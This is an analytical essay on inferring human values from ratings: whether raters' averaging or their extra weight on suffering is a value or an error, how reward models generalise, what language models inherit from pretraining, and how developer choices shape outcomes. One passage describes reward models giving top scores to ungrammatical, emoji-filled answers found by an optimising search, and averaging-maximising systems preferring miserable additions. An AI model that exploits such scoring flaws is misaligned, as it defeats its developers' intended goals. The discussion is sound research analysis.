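Researchers who fit models of risky choice have a similar problem. As *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) notes, choices between gambles that can only lose money reveal only the product of how heavily someone weighs losses and how decisively they pick the better option. Gambles that can also win money separate the two, because decisiveness affects both gains and losses, while the extra weight applies only to losses.

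To separate m from e, a researcher could ask people how intense each feeling is without asking how much it matters. If they called the suffering twice as intense, m would be about 1.55. This assumes that they use the same impression of intensity when they judge the world. The researcher would also need to know how intense the feelings really are, because if torture is twice as intense as falling in love, nobody is exaggerating. Even a well-measured m could partly reflect a mistake, such as a habit of dwelling on the worst part of any description.

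### Three kinds of learner

Learners that see identical ratings can reach opposite conclusions, depending on what their designers assumed about the raters.

| Learner | Better life | World that is 70% happy |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes only random errors | A | Worse than nothing |
| Corrects for neglect of length | B | Worse than nothing |
| Corrects for a 3.1-fold exaggeration of suffering | A | Better than nothing |
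| Corrects for both | B | Better than nothing |
| Keeps several explanations | Undecided | Undecided |

The first learner is a standard reward model. If raters choose between A and B according to S/n, with random errors and β = 1, about 64% of them pick A. The model fits this by scoring A 0.57 higher than B, the difference between their averages. If raters compare the 70% world with no world in the same way, about 56% choose no world, and the model gives the 70% world a negative score. The model treats both habits as values, in effect assuming that a = 1 and m = 3.1. This is correct only if people actually value averages and give suffering three times the weight.

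A learner with a built-in error model corrects for the biases its designer listed and no others. If the list includes neglect of a life's length but not exaggeration of suffering, the learner corrects the ratings of lives and leaves the judgments of worlds unchanged. If the raters really do value a life's average quality, that correction misrepresents their values.

The designer must also decide how large each error is. Suppose they treat the raters' extra weight on suffering as a form of loss aversion and take its size from experiments with money. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, describe three meta-analyses with estimates that people weigh losses 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07 times as heavily as gains. The third estimate comes from reanalysing the data behind the first.

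Dividing 3.1 by each estimate leaves weights of 1.58, 2.37 and 2.90. The 70% world scores +0.23 with the first weight, −0.01 with the second and −0.17 with the third, so it is better than nothing only with the first. The designer's choice of meta-analysis would therefore determine whether the learner concludes that the world is worth having, even though none of the meta-analyses studied happiness or suffering. This is a milder version of the earlier finding that a nearly correct error model can still produce badly wrong values.

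### Acting on several explanations

The third kind of learner keeps all the explanations and gives each a probability. Since every explanation fits the ratings equally well, even after a million ratings the learner still has the probabilities its designer started with.

Spreading them evenly does not make them neutral. If every value of a from 0 to 1 is equally likely, B has a 57% chance of being the better life. But the designer could have written the same explanations as S/n^(b²), with every value of b from 0 to 1 equally likely, and the chance would then be 76%.

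The learner could act without asking anyone whenever its explanations agree. Consider a patient whose life so far has averaged +9 and who could have five more years:

- If the years would be at +9.5, they raise the life's value for every a, because they increase both the sum and the average. The system can recommend the treatment.
- If the years would be at −2, they lower its value for every a, and the system can advise against the treatment.
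- If the years would be at +5, the answer depends on a, and the system can leave the choice to the patient.

Similarly, if m is between 1 and 3.1, every explanation implies that a world with more than 76% happy people is good and one with fewer than half is bad. Acting on conclusions that hold under every explanation seems sensible, but it leaves a wide range of cases undecided. For example, many treatments late in life probably offer years that are pleasant but below the patient's average.

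If the system has to choose within that range, it could pick the option with the highest expected value. It then needs a common scale for the explanations. Suppose it gives a 70% chance to m = 3.1 and a 30% chance to m = 1. If happiness counts the same under both, the 70% world has an expected score of

0.7 × (−0.23) + 0.3 × 0.40 = −0.04

and is slightly worse than nothing. The designer could equally hold the value of suffering fixed and let the value of happiness vary. Dividing each score by m leaves the second at 0.40 and changes the first to −0.07. The expected score becomes

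0.7 × (−0.07) + 0.3 × 0.40 = +0.07

and the world is slightly better than nothing. The ratings favour neither scale, so the designer has another normative assumption to make.

### Beyond the cases people rated

Lives A and B differ in value by less than 10% under every explanation, so a wrong choice between them might be tolerable. The explanations diverge much more when a system looks for the best life instead of comparing two given ones. Suppose someone's first year has a pleasantness of 10, each later year is 0.1 lower than the one before, and the system decides how long the life should last.

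| a | Best length of life |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 years |
| 0.5 | 67 years |
| 0.75 | 40 years |
| 1 | 1 year |

With a = 0, each year raises the life's score as long as that year's pleasantness is above zero, but with a = 1 the second year lowers the average, so the best life ends after the first year. A reward model that had learned S/n would score this one-year life highest even if it had been trained only on ratings of lives lasting several decades.

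If developers asked people about one-year lives, most would presumably rate them poorly. S/n would then no longer fit their ratings, and the learner would need a more complicated rule. This correction works for the cases someone thinks to ask about, but a system that searches for high scores may find others.

As another example, suppose a system can add either 10 people at +100 or 100 people at −10 to a world of 1,000 people at −100. The first option raises the average to −98.0 and the second raises it to −91.8, so a system that maximises the average adds the 100 people whose lives are not worth living. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) states the general result that, when the existing population is miserable on average, the average view ranks adding enough people with bad lives above adding any given group with good ones. The participants who approved of adding 1,000 people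 at −90 to a world at −100 were never offered the alternative of adding people with good lives.

Treating averaging as an error and maximising the sum also leads to conclusions that many people reject. 200,000 people at +1 have a greater total than 1,000 people at +100, so the sum favours a huge population with lives barely worth living. Philosophers call this the *Repugnant Conclusion*. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) cites a proof by Gustaf Arrhenius that every complete ranking of populations leads to at least one of six such conclusions. A designer therefore cannot expect that removing raters' errors will produce a rule that looks right in every case.

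Extra weight on suffering matters most near the break-even share. A world that is 75% happy scores −0.025 per person with m = 3.1 and +0.35 with m = 1.6. If a system adds up these scores over ten billion people, it would rank this world far below an empty one when m = 3.1 and far above it when m = 1.6. If the system used m = 3.1 and could not raise the share of happy people, the empty world would be its best option.

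Real reward models also give high scores to responses unlike anything their raters saw. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used an automated search to find the highest-scoring short answers to questions about the best or worst thing ever. Many of these answers were ungrammatical, and emojis were common. Such answers are easy to recognise as mistakes, but a recommendation based on averaging could be harder to spot because it would be written in ordinary sentences and agree with people's ratings.

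### How language models weigh gains and losses

No one appears to have published a direct test of whether language models or reward models average over the years of a life, or give suffering extra weight when they judge a population. The closest experiments on negativity weighting are about money.

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked nine chat models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose up to £12. When each outcome had its own prompt, eight of the nine rated gains more strongly than equal losses, whereas people in the same task had rated the two about equally. Google's Gemini 3 Flash rated large gains at the top of the scale but large losses only about halfway to the bottom. A model trained only to continue text showed the same tilt towards gains, though the researchers treat that result as preliminary.

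The tilt depended on how the models were asked. When two of them rated all the outcomes in a single prompt, their ratings became almost proportional to the amounts of money. The tilt disappeared in one model, and the other now rated losses slightly more strongly than gains. When the nine models chose between gambles and sure amounts, they gave losses between 0.88 and 1.59 times the weight of gains.

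Other studies of choices also find no consistent pattern. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports a weight on losses of about 1 for versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 that reason before answering. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) found that some models weighed losses more heavily than gains, while others did the reverse. A developer who used language models as raters could end up with very different weights on small losses of money, depending on the model and the prompt. None of these results shows how models would weigh severe suffering against happiness.

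Language models can also copy a bias from a text that describes it as a bias. Yechiam and Tarabeih gave two older models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, the abstract of one of the three meta-analyses and then offered them a series of gambles. The stronger the loss aversion reported in the abstract, the more loss-averse the models' choices were. But the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, so they may have been following instructions. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that models pick up biases from the psychology papers in their training data.

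Another experiment by Yechiam and Tarabeih is closer to inferring values from behaviour. They told the models that two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, were worth exactly the same, and that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone indifferent between the currencies would make that choice, because 12 is more than 11. The models still favoured Tenits in their own later choices, as if people's behaviour had shown that they liked Tenits more.

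Tests with moral content are harder to interpret. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) tested 11 models on medical dilemmas where helping a patient conflicts with avoiding harm, and found that some prioritized helping the patient while others prioritized avoiding harm. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) found that most models strongly reject harming some people to help others. But a model could reject such harm because it treats causing harm as wrong, and still weigh happiness and suffering equally when nobody has to cause either.

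### How language models judge gifts and whole lives

The effect closest to averaging that researchers have tested in language models is the *less-is-better effect*, in which people judge a smaller thing more favourably because it compares well with others of its kind. In the original experiment, people thought someone who gave an expensive scarf was more generous than someone who gave a cheap coat, even though the coat cost more. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) reports that a GPT model showed this effect far more strongly than people do. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) had models answer as simulated copies of real survey participants, and the DeepSeek models showed no such effect, so results from one model are a poor guide to how another will behave.

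*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) tested 20 language models on sharing out resources and found that most favour efficiency even if it creates severe inequality. If the number of recipients is fixed, this finding doesn't distinguish a preference for higher totals from a preference for higher averages, because whatever raises the total also raises the average.

Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) ran the study closest to the life ratings, *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*. They wrote 28 short biographies and varied details such as income and age at death, which ranged from 60 to 90. About 2,900 Americans and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then read pairs of these biographies and chose which life they would prefer. Both favoured longer lives. If readers assumed that the extra years were about as pleasant as the rest, this counts against strict averaging, since such years leave the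 average unchanged. But the researchers did not vary how pleasant the last years were, so the choices do not show how people or the model would judge a wonderful life that ends with mildly pleasant years.

GPT-5.4's choices predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. The researchers estimate that its choices matched the majority's preference in 86% of pairs when it answered immediately and 92% when it reasoned first. But reasoning did not bring it closer to people on the value of longevity. When it answered immediately, its choices gave a longer life about 1.4 times as much weight, relative to income, as people's choices did, a difference that could be due to chance. When it reasoned first, the ratio was about 2.3.

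This might mean that reasoning corrected a human tendency to undervalue length, or that it made the model focus too much on a number that is easy to compare. Abdel Haq and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet tell whether language models recover people's preferences or reproduce biases that look like preferences. They suggest testing the models on decisions where the best rule is known, but there is no agreed rule for valuing a life.

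### What reward models absorb before they see ratings

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model that has already learned from a vast amount of text, and the reward model keeps some of what was learned there in addition to what it learns from raters. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each model gave to every possible one-word answer. Models built on Llama tended to give higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

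The researchers found the same difference in the original language models, before any preference training. To check whether the preference data were responsible, they trained new reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same set of about 77,000 comparisons with identical settings. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. With a different dataset, it took about 100,000 comparisons to largely close the gap. The same number did not close the gap between either model and Alibaba's Qwen.

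A gap also remained between two existing reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because their training method deliberately preserves more of the original language model. The controlled experiments are good evidence that two reward models can learn different values from the same human judgments.

These results concern single words, so they don't show how a model combines good and bad. The earlier study by Christian, Kirk and colleagues is slightly more relevant because it compared how reward models respond to positive and negative words. When the question asked for the best thing ever, scores in nine of the ten models depended more on differences among positive words than among negative ones. When it asked for the worst thing, the reverse was true on average, but in only five of the ten models. A more negative word is a better answer to the second question, so this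 is not negativity weighting. But it suggests that asking raters which response is better, as developers usually do, may teach a reward model less about differences among bad responses than asking which is worse.

If reward models can inherit a preference for "freedom" or "love", they could plausibly inherit a habit of averaging too, especially if few of the comparisons they learn from involve the length of a life or the size of a population. A reward model that ranked life A above life B might then reflect its raters, the writers of its training text, or both. To investigate, developers could build reward models from several language models, train them on the same comparisons, and have each score A and B. If the rankings differed, the raters could not be the only source. If every model ranked A first, the developers could retrain the models without the comparisons that involve length and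 see whether the ranking changed.

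## Who decides what counts as an error

Raters who judge a life by its average pleasantness prefer life A, 30 years at +9, to life B, the same 30 years plus five more at +5. Their ratings do not show whether this preference is a value or an error. Before a system can act on the ratings, someone has to decide which it is, and that could be the system's developers, economists with a theory of welfare, the raters themselves or the public.

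### What developers want from raters

Suppose 60% of a chatbot's raters prefer A, while its developers think B is better because it contains more happiness. Whether the developers should overrule the raters depends on what they hired the raters to do. Coyne distinguishes three roles.

In the *extension* role, raters apply the developers' judgment to cases the developers have no time to consider. If the developers disagree with a rating, they have no reason to keep it. Ouyang and colleagues took this approach at OpenAI and wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences". They answered raters' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

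A screening test like this could remove averaging before training begins. Suppose the developers favour totals, and 10% of the test questions compare lives like A and B. An applicant who averages, and agrees with the developers on 80% of the other questions, scores 72% and probably fails. An otherwise identical applicant who adds scores 82% and passes.

In the *evidence* role, raters know something that the developers do not, and their ratings may be evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe. If there is also a fact about which life is better, the developers should weigh the majority's judgment against whatever else they know, including whether the raters noticed how long each life lasted. Adding raters helps only if they are more often right than wrong. The majority of 101 independent raters is right about 98% of the time if each rater has a 60% chance of being right,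 but only about 2% of the time if a common habit lowers that chance to 40%. The developers therefore need some idea of whether averaging is an error before they can tell what the majority's judgment is evidence for.

Ratings can also be evidence of what a community thinks. In that case the 60–40 split is the finding, and correcting it would make it less accurate.

Coyne's main example of the evidence role is 2022 work at Anthropic, where researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not select workers for agreement.

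In the *authority* role, raters settle the question, much as a jury or legislature does. The developers then accept A even if they still think B is better. A single contractor has no such authority, but Coyne suggests that a group could acquire it if its members were a random or representative sample of the public and the developers agreed to follow its decisions. The group's authority would have limits. Its verdict about harm, for example, would still have to reflect a reasonable view of what harm is. Preferring A to B would probably pass this test, but approving of 1,000 extra people who suffer almost as much as anyone can imagine might not.

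| Role of the raters | What developers do if 60% prefer A | How they check the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the developers' judgment | Overrule them if the developers prefer B | Compare them with the developers' own answers |
| Give evidence about a fact | Weigh the majority against other evidence | See whether competent raters agree |
| Give evidence about a community's views | Record the split | See whether the raters represent the community |
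| Decide with authority | Accept A, if majority rule is fair here | See whether the selection was random or representative |

Coyne recommends giving human judgments different roles for different questions. Treating them as evidence suits questions with a standard outside the developers' control, such as medical accuracy or what a community finds offensive. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and no standard settles the matter, the choice is between extension and authority.

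To apply this advice to averaging, a developer must first decide whether there is a fact about how the years of a life combine. Philosophers disagree about that too. If there is no such fact, the case for extension is that developers have an interest in how their product communicates with people, and that someone clearly remains responsible when it causes harm. The case against is that a few people would impose their view on everyone who uses the system. Coyne favours extension for matters of style, but authority for political controversies. A health programme's rule for comparing lives seems closer to a political question than to one of style.

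If developers choose raters for agreeing with them, those raters can extend the developers' judgment but cannot speak independently for the public. Coyne warns that a company might call its raters independent judges while keeping control of the results. It could then appear to share responsibility for a harmful answer that was its own.

### What economists assume about welfare

Economists similarly have to decide which features of the options matter to a person's welfare when that person's choices vary with the circumstances. A *context property* is much the same as Bernheim and Rangel's ancillary condition. It influences the choice, but the economist considers it irrelevant to welfare. The person may disagree. For instance, an economist might think a voter ought to care that a politician manipulates social media, while the voter regards this as ordinary campaigning.

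Methods for inferring welfare from choices rely on some combination of three principles:

- **Normative individualism:** one option can be better for a person than another only if they would choose it in at least one context. If they would choose it in every context, it is better.
- **Normative context-independence:** which option is better for a person does not change with the context.
- **Consumer sovereignty:** whatever a person chooses in a context is better for them in that context.

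All three principles are consistent if the person makes the same choice in every context. But suppose someone prefers life A when they see the two lives one at a time and life B when they see them side by side. Consumer sovereignty then implies that A is better in the first case and B in the second, while context-independence implies that the same life is better in both. An economist has to give up one of these two principles or decline to rank the lives. Individualism does not help, because the person chooses each life in one of the contexts.

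The main approaches in economics respond to this person in different ways.

| Approach | Which life is better for this person? |
|---|---|
| Use only choices that never conflict | No answer |
| Reconstruct the choice without the influence of context | Whichever they would then choose, if there is a single answer |
| Estimate preferences in a laboratory and treat departures as noise | Whichever the best-fitting model favours |
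| Protect people's opportunity to choose for themselves | Whichever they choose at the time |
| Add up the pleasure of each moment | B |

The last approach comes from Kahneman, who once thought that policies should increase good experiences even if people did not describe themselves as happier. It settles the question of averaging, since five additional pleasant years always increase the total. But the economist chooses the rule for combining moments. Kahneman later gave more weight to how people remember and evaluate their lives, and that standard might favour A.

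Individualism also commits an economist who accepts it to treating consistent averaging as a value. If someone prefers A however the lives are presented, they never choose B, so A must be better for them. To call the averaging an error, the economist would have to reject the idea that welfare must follow a person's actual choices.

Conflicting choices could be combined by treating contexts as voters, but this may not give an answer. Suppose there is also a life C, and a person ranks the three lives A, B, C in one context, B, C, A in another and C, A, B in a third. A beats B in two of the three contexts, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two, so no life beats both of the others. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which is about combining different people's rankings, shows that the problem is not limited to majority voting.

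*Consumer autonomy* is a weaker principle than consumer sovereignty. It allows an economist to treat a choice as a guide to welfare only if the person knows about every property of the context that influenced it. This knowledge is a minimum requirement, and the person should also accept the influence, because a smoker may know exactly what triggers a craving and still wish that it had no effect. Defenders of the principle would therefore tell people what affects their choices instead of calculating what they would choose without those influences. They also suggest that people compare how the same decision looks from different contexts, and treat a choice as an error if they reject it from another point of view.

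For the life ratings, developers could tell raters that people often change their answer when they see the lives side by side, then let them decide again. This would deal well with the effect of presentation, but less clearly with neglect of length. A context property is something irrelevant that affects a choice. A rater who overlooks length fails to respond to something that may be relevant, so the autonomy condition would not exclude that rating. If the economist instead describes the rater as responding to the average, and considers the average irrelevant, the condition requires the rater to know about it. Both descriptions fit the same rating, so the economist has to choose between them.

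### Asking people to confirm their choices

The person who made a choice may be better able to judge whether it was a mistake. In *Which choices merit deference?*, Ferreira proposes using *confirmed choices*, which are the choices that people would want themselves to repeat at the time someone evaluates their welfare.

Ferreira's example is Norah, who chooses an apple when she orders a snack a week ahead but a chocolate bar when she can eat it immediately. In the experiment that inspired the example, between 62% and 82% of people who had chosen a healthy snack in advance switched to an unhealthy one when the time came. A method that uses only consistent choices cannot rank Norah's snacks, and one that favors choices made after slow deliberation will probably pick the apple. Ferreira would ask Norah which choice she would want to make again, and if she confirmed only the chocolate bar, he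 would conclude that it was better for her.

Asking people what they think they would choose is different from asking what they would want themselves to choose. Ferreira cites a survey in which 929 people answered both questions about hypothetical choices, such as between a job that allows more sleep and one that pays more. The two answers differed in 28% of 7,302 pairs.

Ferreira gives three reasons to trust confirmed choices. They leave out preferences that a person no longer wants to satisfy. They also reflect parts of well-being that may not be visible from choices alone, such as regret and living by one's own values. And trusting them respects people's authority over their own lives, which he thinks requires respecting the choices they want respected, rather than every choice they have made.

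The method can exclude a choice as evidence of what is better for someone, but it cannot infer that the opposite choice is better. If Norah smokes every day and would want herself not to, Ferreira does not conclude that giving up is better for her. He leaves the two options unranked and suggests offering help to smokers who want to quit. Similarly, a rater's withdrawal of a preference for A does not show that they prefer B.

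Suppose 100 people rate the lives, and 60 prefer A while 40 prefer B. If the developers ask only the 60 to reconsider and 25 of them withdraw their answers, B wins by 40 to 35. If the developers also ask the 40 to reconsider and 10 of them withdraw, A wins by 35 to 30. A developer who already suspects that averaging is an error may be tempted to question only the people who average.

Confirmation can also be unreliable. After a night out drinking, Norah may say that she does not want to go to the theatre again, although she would love to go next week. For difficult decisions, Ferreira suggests giving people information, presenting the question in several ways, pointing out inconsistencies and asking them to promise honest answers. Some of these steps are uncontroversial, such as stating the length of each life, but others could influence the result. A rater who reads that B contains every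 good year in A may withdraw a preference for A, while one who reads that the extra years lower the average may confirm it. Whoever prepares the information has to decide whether to include one of these statements, both or neither.

Ferreira's argument also concerns what is good for people by their own judgment. It supports letting Norah decide about her snacks and letting a patient decide about extra years of treatment. It gives less reason to defer to someone judging a stranger's life or a population, even if they confirm their answer.

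Armstrong makes a related proposal for AI systems. When he combines a person's preferences into one utility function, their preferences about preferences can raise or lower the weight of the others. For example, someone who wants to be less afraid of rare dangers, or to dwell less on suffering, could tell a system to give that concern less weight. But people can be wrong about which of their preferences to keep. Someone may want to lose a harmless taste only because others mock it. A system that always follows preferences about preferences assumes that the wish to change is more reliable than the taste.

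### People who keep their answer after hearing the other side

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested what people do when they hear a reason to consider their choice an error. They used the kind of choices that had led Savage to change his mind about Allais's puzzle. Savage had relied on the *sure-thing principle*, the principle that a decision should not depend on outcomes that are the same under every option.

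The experiment had three steps:

1. People made a set of choices that either followed the principle or violated it.
2. They read arguments for the opposite behaviour. Those who had violated the principle read a case for it, and those who had followed it read a case against it.
3. They made the choices again.

Violating the principle was still the most common pattern. The sample was small, and because the choices were hypothetical, participants had little reason to think carefully. But *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?* reports a replication with 147 people who had a financial incentive to choose what they really preferred, and violations again persisted after they had read the arguments.

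On Ferreira's view, if someone would want to repeat the choice after reading the case against it, they have confirmed the choice and an evaluator should respect it. Armstrong's approach would probably lead to the same conclusion, provided the person also wants to keep the preference behind the choice. A developer who regards the sure-thing principle as a requirement of rationality would still count the choice as an error. The experiment cannot settle this disagreement, but it is evidence against assuming that people will recognise such violations as mistakes once someone explains them.

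People may also keep an answer because they misunderstood the argument or dislike backing down. Some researchers would therefore give more weight to the judgments of people whom other evidence shows to be rational. If such people endorse a rule after reflection, that seems a better reason to accept it than the fact that many people follow it. But someone still has to choose the test of rationality, and a test that required people to obey the sure-thing principle would exclude everyone who rejects it.

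A similar experiment on averaging would give people who prefer A the arguments for B, and people who prefer B the arguments for A. The results could show how many people regard their own averaging as a mistake. Caviola and colleagues found that reflection moved people part of the way towards judging by totals, but they only told participants to think hard and did not present arguments for either rule.

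### What OpenAI asked the public

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries that OpenAI used to revise the Spec. About a third of the respondents lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

Participants judged answers to between 5 and 20 prompts without reading the Spec. OpenAI had chosen the prompts because people might disagree about the best answer. For each prompt, participants ranked four possible answers and explained their ranking. They also scored criteria that OpenAI had written for judging the answers and wrote some of their own.

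A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. This agreement is hard to interpret as support for the Spec, because the model had learned from human preference data and could have used that to fill gaps in the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that this probably influenced the model's rankings.

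OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into changes. In one, a language model proposed new wording and tested whether it improved agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a language model checked whether people's explanations supported them. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. They also considered matters participants had not judged, such as whether a permissive rule could allow large-scale manipulation. The company did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

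In Coyne's terms, the participants gave evidence about public opinion, and OpenAI kept the authority to decide. This was reasonable for a first attempt with a limited sample, but it means the survey does not make the public responsible for the resulting rules.

The survey also gave people little chance to say how different goods should combine, because they ranked the answers to each prompt without having to weigh one principle against another. For example, they could approve of erotica without considering the safety of children or users' emotional dependence. OpenAI lists this among the study's limitations and says people need more context and more time to deliberate. A survey about lives could ask whether adding five mild years improves a wonderful life. It could also ask participants whether they would want a system to follow their first answer or the one they gave after hearing both sides.

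Other methods give the public more control. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, which Coyne discusses, a representative group chooses the principles, and a language model applies them. *Jury learning* predicts how each rater would judge an answer, and its user decides which groups make up the jury and in what proportion. A developer could use it to see how the ranking of A and B changes with the jury's composition, but would still have to pick the jury.

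### What the laboratories' documents decide

OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values so they can use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. The new version is based on five values. A model should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm low, be honest and open, support people's ability to decide for themselves, and take care over its work and the people it affects.

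OpenAI writes the Model Spec and sets its boundaries. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developers. OpenAI also describes harm minimization as respecting firm safety limits and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. A model could do all this and still have no rule for deciding whether extra years that lower a life's average well-being make the life better, or how much happiness outweighs a given amount of suffering.

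The revised Spec is more specific about correcting people's judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage on what a model should do when it expects someone to regret a decision, using an angry email as the example. The model can mention consequences the user may have overlooked and help them reflect, but it should not treat the decision it predicts they would eventually make as one they have already made. OpenAI's reason is that a model that privately decides what people "really" want replaces their judgment with its own.

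As in Ferreira's proposal, the person has the last word, and a model may not simply act on a reconstructed preference. Suppose a patient refuses a treatment because the extra years would be less happy than the rest of their life. A model that follows the passage could point out that the years would still be pleasant and ask whether that matters. It could not override the refusal on the grounds that the patient was mistakenly averaging happiness. Its choice of what to mention could still affect the decision, as could the information Ferreira would give people.

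The passage applies when a user can reflect and answer. It is less useful for ratings people gave during training, when developers must decide what to do with a preference for A long before any patient talks to the model. By the time one does, training may have influenced which consequences the model mentions.

OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explains why the company does not want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own. If OpenAI trained them to decide which instructions to obey based on its view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It prefers that models follow the Spec and the applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people disagree with the result. This explicit choice about who should make moral decisions limits how far OpenAI imposes its own answers. But if a health agency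 asks a model to rank treatments and gives no rule for comparing lives, the model has no instruction on that point, and its answer will depend on what it learned in training.

Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's Model Spec is a constitution for its model Claude. According to Mowshowitz, the Model Spec consists mainly of principles and rules of action, while the constitution emphasises character and virtue. This difference does not obviously help with averaging, because a person of good character who cares about a patient could think either that the mild years are worth having or that the life is better without them.

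Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, also divides the decision between people and a model. The designers choose the principles, and a language model uses them to judge answers in place of human raters. Coyne points out that the model interprets these principles using its earlier training. If the principle were to choose the answer that leads to better lives, the model's interpretation of "better" would determine whether the average or the total mattered. That interpretation could come from the people who wrote its training text, who were not acting as judges.

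### Decisions that developers make by default

A developer can also decide how goods combine through the instructions given to raters, without writing any principle. Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". As Coyne notes, a labeller could read this as a request to apply company policy, their own standards or those of the community. A question such as "Which life is better?" is ambiguous in another way, since one rater may consider how good the life is at a typical moment and another everything it contains. The instruction "Count every good year in the life's favour" would make the choice of adding explicit, so critics could read and dispute it. The shorter question leaves the choice to the raters, and the developer may not know that the raters have made one.

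Another decision concerns what the reward model learns when raters disagree. If the developers record only that the majority prefers A, the model learns to predict A with as much confidence as its training allows. If they record the 60–40 split, then with β = 1 the best-fitting difference in scores is

ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

in favour of A. The second method keeps the information that many people disagreed, but it still ranks A higher. Neither method asks whether the majority made a mistake.

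The result can also depend on who the raters are. Suppose 70% of one group prefers A and only 20% of another does. If the first group supplies 80% of the raters, the overall share for A is

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60

But if the two groups are equally large in the population, the share should be

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45

and B is the majority's choice. Developers who count every rating equally may think of this as leaving the data alone, but it gives the first group four times as much influence as the second. They could correct the weights if their aim is to represent the population. If they want the raters to extend their own judgment, they have no reason to do so.

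Developers also combine different kinds of good when they train a model on several scores at once. Suppose one score, h, measures how helpful an answer is, and another, d, measures how harmful it is. The overall reward might be

r = h − w × d

where w is the weight on harm. An answer with h = 3 and d = 1.2 gets 1.8 if w is 1, and one with h = 1 and d = 0 gets 1, so the model learns to prefer the first. If w is 2, the first answer gets only 0.6 and the second is better. The order changes when w is about 1.67. This weight has the same function as the extra weight that people give to suffering, and with w = 1 the developers have chosen to give harm no extra weight on the scales they are using.

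Developers may have good reasons for setting w to 1, or they may have left it there because the formula looked simpler. Coyne recommends rating each quality separately, and notes that someone must then decide how much each one counts. A single overall rating also depends on a weighting, usually one that the raters chose without explaining it. If developers publish w and their reason for choosing it, other people can at least object.
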